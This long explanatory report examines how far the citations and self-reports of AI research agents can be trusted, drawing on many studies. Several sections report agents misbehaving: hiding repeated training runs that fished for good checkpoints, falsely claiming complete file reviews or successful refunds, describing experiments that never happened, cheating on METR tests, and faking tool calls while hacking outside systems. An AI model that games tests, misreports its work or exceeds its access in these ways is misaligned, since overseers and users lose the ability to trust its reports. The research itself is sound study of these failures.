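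In one case, a researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter for the company's intention to keep most of its major holdings. The orchestrator paraphrased the note and dropped the citation, so the reader couldn't check the claim against its source. In another case, a researcher cited a press release for the accounting firm PwC's $1 billion investment in AI and for the claim that this was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. The release includes the $1 billion figure but not the percentage, which came from other pages.

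The table shows how often each agent made a mistake of any kind, and how many of the errors in the finished reports the researchers traced to that agent. The results come from 20 research questions.

| System and agent | Output with a mistake | Share of errors in final reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q: searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q: researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q: orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
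| MS-Agent: searcher's summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent: researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent: reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent: orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit: searcher's summaries | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit: researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit: orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

AI-Q and MS-Agent use stronger models for the orchestrator than for the agents below it, and the stronger models make different kinds of mistakes. About 56% of the sentences by AI-Q's researcher contained something its input didn't support, and these hallucinations made up 79% of its mistakes. The figure for AI-Q's orchestrator was about 10% of sentences, and most of its other mistakes concerned citations. MS-Agent's orchestrator had no hallucinations in the sample, but some of its citations pointed to another agent's internal notes, which a reader can't open.

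TrajectoryKit uses the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every agent, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source that didn't contain it. So with stronger models, the main fault seems to shift from lower agents inventing facts to the orchestrator making citation errors. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this directly, which would require running one system with the same model in every role.

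In this study, a hallucination can be true. The tests flagged two details in a sentence about Japanese consumers because the orchestrator's input didn't support them, although the cited web page discussed some of these points. The model may have known them from training. A false claim on a web page, however, passes every test if the agents copy and cite it correctly.

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in most of its sentences, but the tracing method attributed few of the final errors to it, partly because the final report doesn't use everything in the notes. The method also works backwards and stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. More errors may therefore have started earlier than the 84.7% suggests. In one chain, a searcher invented a claim that the researcher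 and orchestrator both repeated faithfully, so comparing either agent's output with its input would not have revealed the invention.

Agents that worked on one document at a time were the most reliable. Mistakes appeared in 0.9% of MS-Agent's page summaries, compared with 62.0% of AI-Q's summaries, which combined all the results of a search. Hirsch and colleagues therefore changed AI-Q so that its orchestrator received extracts from the original pages instead of notes from its researchers. Over 50 questions, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. An instruction not to use uncited information worked about as well. These averages have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so the true gain could be noticeably smaller or larger.

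### Invented figures in an agent's input

Once an invented figure is in the notes, a later agent may treat it like any other figure. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) tested how such figures affect decisions, using questions that no available information could settle, such as whether Bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days. Twelve models could make a forecast with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any forecast as a commitment.

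In 40 stock-market cases, the models committed to an answer 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when also given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The rate fell to 3.5% when the panel visibly belonged to a different asset, so adding data didn't always make the models more likely to commit.

Aggarwal tested whether the panel's information mattered or only its appearance by replacing the real figures for 24 other market events with figures for the same asset from another date. The altered panels were internally consistent, so a model could not have detected the change by checking the arithmetic.

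| What the models saw | Share that committed |
|---|---|
| Short panel with real figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel with real figures | 37.6% |
| Full panel with six indicators replaced | 38.3% |
| Full panel with every figure replaced | 36.8% |

The false figures worked about as well as the real ones. (The paper's abstract implies that the 24.5% refers to models that saw no panel, but its methods section describes a short panel with prices and two indicators.)

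Most of these commitments were cautious. If Aggarwal had counted only forecasts at least 15 percentage points away from 50%, the commitment rate in the 40 cases with a full panel would have been 7.5%, not 54.0%. The panel mainly led models to offer a weak forecast when they would otherwise have declined to give one. The forecasts were still slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, with a Brier score of 0.281 against 0.250.

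The effect also depended heavily on the model. With the 24 events, three Claude models produced most of the increase, four other models never committed, and three others committed almost every time, whatever they were shown. The models could read the panels. In a related experiment, they correctly answered 99.9% of questions when the panel contained the answer. Asking them to judge first whether the question was knowable cut commitment in the 40 cases from 54.0% to 10.2%.

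Aggarwal supplied the false figures, but in a deep research system they may come from another agent. The experiment doesn't show how often that happens, but it suggests why a later agent may fail to stop the error. Unless the agent goes back to the source, it has no reason to doubt an invented figure that is consistent.

### False reports of the agent's own work

An agent's report often describes what the agent did as well as what it found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch AI judged their success against a recent human invention that the models had never seen.

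Sol's method achieved only 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real gain. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

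Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. The write-ups described the new methods in detail but left out that the methods did little or already existed, so a reader who checked each sentence separately might have found nothing false. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher by partly reconstructing the human invention, which it had probably learned about in training, but its write-up didn't mention the original.

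In other cases, the agent says it did something it didn't do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 12 models with five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files in each task were together short enough for the models to process at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

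In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. It didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. Of the 988 runs without an admission, the agent had opened every file in just 366 (37%), so the lack of a warning usually didn't mean that the agent had looked at everything.

The false claims hid missed defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap did let their users know that the review was incomplete. They missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were harder to find.

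In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the main agent to delegate work to sub-agents made it more likely that the agents between them opened every file. But of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83% to 100%, depending on the model, still did not disclose the gap. The main agent may have only a sub-agent's report that a file was read, and Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 sometimes passes on such claims without verifying them.

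Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be hard to complete thoroughly, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers suggest that training may reward reports for looking finished, without any check of the work behind them. This is similar to the pressure on models to answer questions when they don't know the answer, but the experiment didn't test what caused the false claims.

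Agents that write whole research papers have more opportunities to misreport their work. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent scientific papers. Graders checked whether the reported numbers matched recorded outputs and whether the described method matched the code (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026). Only 21 of the 135 papers passed every integrity check. Some of the papers that failed described experiments that never took place, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). Reviewers also judged 58 of 64 agent self-assessments too lenient.

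Here too, a low failure rate on individual checks left several papers with at least one failure. GPT-6 Astra passed about 98% of the integrity checks, but only 11 of its 15 papers passed them all. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 91% of the checks, and four of its papers passed them all. The comparison may favour Astra because Astra was also the grader.

### Logs as evidence

The source for a claim about an agent's own work, such as having read 40 files, is the agent's log, since no web page or published paper can confirm it. The log records each action the agent took and what came back, such as the text of a file or an error message. The surrounding software normally records actions as they happen, so a false statement in the final report doesn't change the entry. Smyth and colleagues could test a claim to have reviewed every file by searching the log for lines that each appeared in only one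 file. Epoch AI's researchers found the undisclosed repeats in the same kind of record.

Logs can also change what a test score means. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR found more cheating by Sol in its tests than by any other public model it had evaluated. When METR counted the cheating as failure, it estimated that Sol could complete tasks of about 11.3 hours half the time. When it counted the cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

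A log shows that a document reached the model, but not that the model used it well. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the lines needed to identify it appeared in the log, and 1.8% of the time when any were missing. Missing lines were therefore very good evidence that an agent had missed something, but a log with all the needed lines was weaker evidence that it had found everything. Opening every file is even weaker evidence, because in 17.8% of the runs where the agent did so, it saw less than half of the text.

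An agent that can alter its own log can falsify the evidence of what it did, so a trustworthy log has to be stored where the agent can't write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which agents meant to run in isolation hacked systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Most users won't read a log of several hundred actions, and having another language model check it may not help. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) had five models judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The judges' AUROC never exceeded 0.65, even when they saw the full task specification along with the transcript. They tended to accept a confident closing message, such as one saying that a refund had gone through, as evidence of success. A simple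 statistical classifier trained on examples with known outcomes reached 0.83 on new tasks of the same kind. The judges were mostly older models, and newer ones may do better.

Advani's main evidence came from the simulated companies' databases, which showed whether the refund or booking existed. The agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failed airline tasks and 47% of their failed retail tasks, but only 3% of their failed telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer could check the result independently, for example by seeing whether a phone now worked. Advani cautions that the telecom tasks may differ in other ways, and only one of the three groups of tasks allowed this kind of check.

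A confident false report is easiest to catch when the user can see the outcome directly, as in the telecom result. A customer whose phone still has no signal doesn't need the agent's log to know that the repair failed. Running an agent's code can also expose a false report, but only if the fault affects the case being tried. For example, a billing program can produce the right invoice and still contain the security flaw that the agent claimed to have looked for.

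## What a source trail proves and how it breaks

A customer can see whether a repaired phone works, but readers of a research report seldom have an outcome to look at and must depend on its sources. A reader who follows a citation has five questions to settle, in this order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Can the reader open it?
3. Does it say what the claim says?
4. Is it reliable?
5. Is it still valid?

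An answer can pass any of these checks and fail the next. Suppose the report that gives the tram line's cost as €410 million links to a newspaper article. The model may have invented the address. If the article is real, the newspaper may have taken it down. If the link opens, the article may give €410 million as the budget, not the cost. If it does give that figure as the cost, it may have copied it from a press release that left out the cost of the trams. And a correct figure goes out of date if a court later awards the builder more money. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal account of when people can justifiably rely on an AI system, also separates support for a claim from the source's status, freshness and authority.

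A link beside a claim doesn't show that the model got the claim from that page. The model may have written the sentence from what it learned in training, then found a page to go with it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites earlier work in which up to 57% of citations were of this kind. A claim can also rest on a search result that the answer doesn't cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found such claims in conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Claims with no basis in the search results, which probably came from training, scored poorly for accuracy.

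A page attached after a claim is written can still support it, and a reader can still check it. But it is weaker evidence than a page the model started from, because a search for pages that match a finished sentence will often find one even when the sentence repeats a common misconception.

### Links that lead nowhere

Rao and colleagues measured how often a citation fails at the first two questions. They took the links from reports that ten systems had written for *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks at doctoral level. Two were deep research agents, and eight were language models with web search. Their software requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for the address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it didn't.

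Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links didn't open and 3% to 13% were apparently invented. The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Links | Didn't open | Didn't open and never archived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
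| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

(The paper gives a total of 53,090 links, but its figures for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger number may include the benchmark's other 13 systems.)

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. Google's agent accounts for the whole difference. It supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, while OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than every other system except the two Claude models. The comparison therefore doesn't show that long, many-step research generally leads to invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they had no access to its workings.

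Models that produced more links did not produce more dependable ones. In a second test, on 2,177 questions written by experts, GPT-5.1 produced 46 links per question, and 8.5% of them didn't open. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 28, with 9.4% not opening, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 11, with 4.2% not opening. Three models are too few to show that a long list causes bad links. The links also came from the search tools' records, which can include pages that the answer never cited. For Claude, the share of links that didn't open varied by subject, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

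### Are the rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, but some errors inflate them. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page that it missed counts as invented once it goes offline. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that other errors outweigh it, mainly because they excluded links to sites that blocked their software, and some of those links might be dead.

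Their own follow-up weakens that argument. They used an ordinary browser to open a sample of 600 unclear links from the second test. Of the links that had returned a "blocked" message, 99.7% led to working sites, so excluding such links hides very few dead ones. The main test also counted failed connections as dead, but about half of those in the sample led to working sites. Some invented links escape the count because many websites redirect an unknown address to a working page. Because the count has errors in both directions, the 3% to 13% is better read as an estimate than as a minimum.

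There is still good evidence that many of the links were invented. Four of OpenAI's models with search gave about 109 dead links in total, and the archive had a copy of none of them. It had copies of about 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent. If the four models had cited real pages that later disappeared, the archive should have held at least some of them.

### Repairing the links

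Software can easily find dead links. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that tests whether a page opens and looks for an archived copy if it doesn't. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Those final rates count only confirmed failures. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, and if 11% of these were dead, as in the browser sample, they would add one or two percentage points. A model also has to act on the program's results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. The experiment also didn't test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, so a model could have passed by swapping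 a dead link for a working but irrelevant one.

Newer agents rarely give broken links or invent references. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that at least 94% of links worked for each of 11 commercial models, and that GPT-5.4 had one failure in 2,159 checks. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested six deep research agents by asking them to find papers on how strongly proteins bind calcium. Five of the six, including GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented no references. But when the agents extracted the measurements from their own reports, accuracy was only 40% for Opus 4.8 and 37% for GPT-5.5.

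Chatbots asked for references on health have done much worse. Tiller and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, put 250 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and also asked for scientific references. The references' median completeness score was 40%, and the middle half of the scores ran from 20% to 67%. None of the chatbots produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) reports faults ranging from wrong authors and broken links to papers that don't exist. Tiller and colleagues used the free versions available in February 2025 and worded their questions to invite misleading answers, so the results don't describe current systems or neutral questions.

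A test of somewhat newer models on the skin condition rosacea still found many fabricated references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT-5.2's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's were fabricated. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so readers had less to check but also less that could mislead them. Extra computation may help, as *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 produced more verifiable references when it reasoned for longer.

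### Citation recall and precision

Once a page opens, the reader has to compare it with the claim. Researchers commonly use two measures of how well the citations in a whole report do on this test:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources support / claims that need a source

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

Suppose the report on the tram line makes four claims.

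| Claim | Sources cited | Do they support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The line opened in May 2023 | City press release, operator's history page | Both do |
| It cost €410 million | Newspaper article | No, this was the budget |
| It has 14 stops | Operator's map | Yes |
| It carries 60,000 passengers a day | None | – |

Two of the four claims have support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations support their claim, so precision is 75%. High precision means little without recall. If the agent deleted the link to the newspaper article, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%, but the reader would lose the only page that exposes the error.

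The scores also depend on how strictly the checker defines support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, counts a citation as precise if the page backs some key points of the statement. The newspaper article would probably pass, because it does give €410 million for the tram line. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) sorts claims into five groups: clearly supported, supported only in vaguer terms, disputed between the sources, contradicted, and not mentioned. A single percentage hides these differences, even though a contradicted claim is much worse for the reader than one the page doesn't mention.

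Neither measure shows whether a claim is true. The passenger figure may be correct even though the report cites no source for it, and the opening date may be wrong if the city's press release is wrong.

### How often current systems' citations hold up

Published scores vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. DeepResearch Bench checks whether the cited page supports the claim, while Onweller and colleagues check the specific facts, numbers and dates in each sentence against the cited page. *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 tasks that the search company Perplexity built from its users' requests, has experts' checklists that include citing the right primary documents. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues collected Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. For *Verifiable by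 Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 14 models extracts from medical guidelines and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim.

| Test | Systems | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 2025 systems, including OpenAI Deep Research and Claude with search | The page supports the claim | 78–94% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | The page supports the specific facts | 39–77% |
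| *DRACO* | Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI agents, and Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | The report meets the checklist for citing primary documents | 42–65% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, September 2026 | At least one cited page supports the statement | 57% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 | The quotation alone supports every detail | 13–78% |

Rao and colleagues report the DeepResearch Bench figures, which cover older systems than most of the other figures in the table. The later results are lower, but the tests are too different to show a trend in citation quality.

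Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, got the best score on DRACO, 64.6%. Perplexity also designed and ran the test, though it had outside experts write the checklists. A report could do well on this measure by linking to the right official documents and still misstate their contents.

Onweller and colleagues found that links almost always worked and that, for the commercial models, more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages often didn't support the specific facts cited to them. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, yet the pages supported the facts only 48% of the time. A reader who opens such a link and sees a page on the expected subject may reasonably feel reassured, but will have learned little about whether the number or date in question is correct.

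More searching lowered the scores further. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models struggled to combine so much material. Part of the fall may come from the method, which scored each sentence against each of its citations separately. A sentence that draws on two pages can fail against both, and reports that use more pages may contain more such sentences. The method also counted uncertain cases as failures and applied each citation to all the uncited sentences just before it.

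In Google's health overviews, about 57% of the checkable cited statements were supported by their sources, but another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. If those needed citations too, only about 40% of factual statements had a supporting citation, excluding those whose sources the researchers couldn't read. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. Agnoli and colleagues mention an earlier study of simpler, non-medical searches in which only 11% of claims lacked support, so the health figures shouldn't be generalized to all of Google's overviews.

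*DREAM* (2026) tested three open-source deep research agents. Two of them rarely attached a source to a specific claim, so they scored 4.8 and 1.0 out of 100 for citation integrity. The agent that scored 4.8, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, still had the highest score of the three for factual accuracy, but a reader had no quick way to confirm any particular statement in its reports.

### Claims that go further than their sources

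Many claims that fail a support check exaggerate something real. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States and asked questions that a reporter might ask. Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. Few of the hallucinations were invented names or numbers. More often, the tools presented an opinion as fact, such as a senator's view, given at a hearing, of the dangers of TikTok. They also added unsupported descriptions, such as that an article was written for a general audience.

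One researcher did all the marking and the sample was small, so the 30% is only a rough estimate. Errors of this kind are hard to catch because a reader who searches the hearing transcript for the claim's key words will find them, and will see the error only by noticing that a particular person was speaking.

Models also overstate how close a source is to the question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) gave six AI systems a set of papers and asked whether earlier work had already answered a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 cases in which a system described a paper as a near match. The papers were real and usually related to the question, but they hadn't studied quite the same thing.

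Exact quotations make exaggeration easier to spot, because the reader can compare the claim with the quotation without opening the document. Software can also check, character by character, that the quotation appears in the source. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98% of its claims. But the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims, compared with 76% for GPT-5.4. For most of the rest, the quotation supported only some of the claim's details.

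Zhang and colleagues then searched the same guideline sections for better quotations. With these, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 85%. Most of its failures were therefore badly chosen quotations for claims the guidelines did support. A failed support check may mean the claim is false, or only that the model cited the wrong passage.

### What a checked citation is worth

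The odds formula shows how much a citation should change a reader's confidence in an answer. Suppose the earlier system, which gets 76 of every 100 answers right, attaches a citation to 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a reader who sees a citation but doesn't open it should still put the chance that the answer is right at 76%.

Now suppose the reader opens the source and compares it with the claim, and that 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones pass this check. These figures are also illustrative. The ratio is 90/15, or 6, so

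odds after the check = 76/24 × 6 = 19

or 95%. In terms of answers, about 68 of the 76 right ones pass and about 4 of the 24 wrong ones do. Of the 28 that fail, about 8 are right, so a failed check lowers the probability to about 27% but doesn't prove the claim false.

The study of research questions provides a small real example. When the systems rechecked their 38 near-match claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones. Right claims therefore passed 75% of the time and wrong ones 19%, a ratio of 3.9. A check with that ratio would raise a 76% chance of being right to between 92% and 93%. But only 32% of these claims were right before the check, and 5 of the 14 that passed were still wrong. Even quite a good check can leave many errors if most of the claims it receives are false.

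Agnoli and colleagues offer some evidence that an unopened citation is a poor sign that an answer is right. They scored the overviews for accuracy and completeness against checklists written by doctors. Overviews with citations earned 39.2% of the available points, while those without earned 40.4%. Even overviews whose statements had more support from the cited pages scored no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that Google's model may rely mostly on its training and attach citations afterwards, though they couldn't test this.

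Checking a claim against its source can still be useful. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and false statements for only 11%. Checking an overview's sentences against their sources can't detect what it left out. The comparison was also between whole overviews, so within a single overview, a statement that its source supports may still be much more likely to be true than one that its source doesn't.

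### Automated checkers make mistakes too

Few readers will check every citation by hand, and most of the results above depend on another language model to do it. Agnoli and colleagues used a program called HallOumi, which marks each statement as supported or unsupported. It agreed with human judgments on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, people considered the statement supported but the program marked it unsupported.

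People judged 67 of the 100 statements supported, so the program passed 51 of 67 supported statements (76%) and 3 of 33 unsupported ones (9%). These rates can correct the program's overall result. It passed 47.1% of all the cited statements in the study, and if s is the true share with support, then

47.1% = 76.1% × s + 9.1% × (1 − s)

which gives s = 56.7%, the figure in the table. Because it rests on only 100 statements, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 45% to 69%. The same rates imply that about a quarter of the statements the program flagged as unsupported in fact had support. Someone who deleted everything it flagged would remove a good deal of well-sourced material.

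A report's score can depend as much on which model grades it as on which system wrote it. In DRACO, three models graded the same reports from Perplexity's best agent and gave overall scores of 50.4%, 70.5% and 75.5%. All three ranked that agent first, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

Checkers can also do worse in use than in testing. Rao and colleagues describe one that detected fake references with 97% accuracy when researchers had generated the fakes to test it, but 90% on real cases. Another was nearly perfect at spotting misused citations when it could read the cited paper, but was right only 66% to 80% of the time when the paper was behind a paywall. Readers can still confirm that a paywalled paper exists, but they can't see the sentence they need to compare with the claim.

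### What sources cannot settle

A claim can match its source exactly and still be false because the source is wrong. Judging whether a source is reliable is harder than checking whether it supports a claim, and the usual signs of quality help only a little. Agnoli and colleagues rated web pages on six criteria, such as whether a page names a qualified author and discloses its funding. The pages cited in Google's overviews scored slightly lower on four of the six than the top ordinary search results, and came more often from commercial health publishers. But scores on one set of criteria had a weak positive relationship with the accuracy and completeness of the overviews, and scores on the other set had a weak negative one.

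Citations also can't show what a report left out. In the study of calcium measurements, Opus 4.8 found more of the references that experts had collected than any other agent did, but it averaged only 54%, and different runs of the same request ranged from 37% to 74%. A reader could have confirmed that every paper cited in one of these reports was genuine without learning that about half of the relevant literature was missing.

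The number of sources also doesn't show how much independent evidence there is. Suppose a claim passes the illustrative check against two sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 6. If the sources are independent, the odds rise from 76/24 to 114, a probability of about 99%. If the second copied the first, it would repeat the claim whether or not it was true, so the probability stays at the 95% given by the first source alone. Three newspapers that report the tram line's cost as €410 million may all have taken the figure from one press release. The reader learns more by finding the release, and the city's accounts behind it, than by opening a fourth newspaper.

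## Whether people check sources, and what checking changes

Sources expose an error only if someone checks them. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on the chatbots that organisations offer to customers and others, and separates three things that studies often confuse. Scepticism is recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking, verification is using one or more sources to check it, and reliance is using the answer in a decision.

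A patient may doubt a chatbot's advice on a dose but follow it anyway because the pharmacy is closed. Another may check the dose, misread the leaflet and take the wrong amount with more confidence than before. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026), a news report on the review, lists successful checking as a separate behaviour and notes that most studies measured reliance. A fall in reliance alone is hard to interpret, because people may have caught the errors or just trusted every answer less.

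### Trust in citations that nobody opens

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults, using answers from Google's AI to nine questions on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Some participants saw the answers with reference links and others without. The links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Some of the links were invented, broken or otherwise invalid, but this did not affect the gain in trust. When Li and Aral looked at each question separately, the gain was statistically clear for only three of the nine.

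Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

For some participants, the software swapped the citations for links from other people's questions. According to the paper's abstract, even these random citations raised trust, but its detailed results give little support for this. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13. By a rough calculation, that is too small to distinguish from no effect in a sample of this size. Random links may also be easier to recognise as bad than invented ones, because anyone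 who moved the mouse over a citation saw its web address. An address about cooking, for example, would look wrong under an answer about the moon.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users in *When Should I Trust This?*, and one said that a link made it seem as if the chatbot had done research. In a later experiment with 5,151 people, they found that source and confidence labels had a small effect on first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

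### How often people open the links

Almost all chatbot users say they check answers at least sometimes. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 39 said they never verified answers, but only 14 said they always did. Recorded behaviour shows much less checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references.

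| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Saying that one verifies at least some answers | 96% of people |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, less for the others |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking a source cited in a Google AI Overview | 1% of visits |

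The 1% may be slightly too low, because Chapekis and colleagues recorded only the first three sources in each overview. They also collected the overviews in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. People clicked an ordinary search result less often when they saw an overview, on 8% of pages compared with 15% of pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often, on 26% of pages with an overview compared with 16% without. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the search, but people who saw overviews may still have been looking for different things from those who didn't.

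The students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. This is harder to explain by a lack of interest in accuracy, since their task was to judge accuracy. Their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

### What checking changes

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested what happens when checking takes one click. They gave 477 people a supposed new health assistant that made false claims, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was either chatty or plain. It came with a small warning icon, a verification button that users had to press, one they could ignore, or no means of checking.

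People found the false information more credible when the assistant was chatty. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people having a weaker sense that they were dealing with a machine incapable of human judgment. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the university's account of the study, reports that the warning icon alone was not enough to counter this. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

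Some of the people who chose to press it may already have been doubtful. Ding and colleagues found that people who looked at a citation trusted the answer less, but that looking at a random citation did not lower their trust in later answers. This suggests that at least some of the doubt came before the check. Liao and Sundar's assistant also gave only false information, so any loss of trust was an improvement. An experiment must also include right answers to show whether checking helps people tell them from wrong ones.

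In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. They could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

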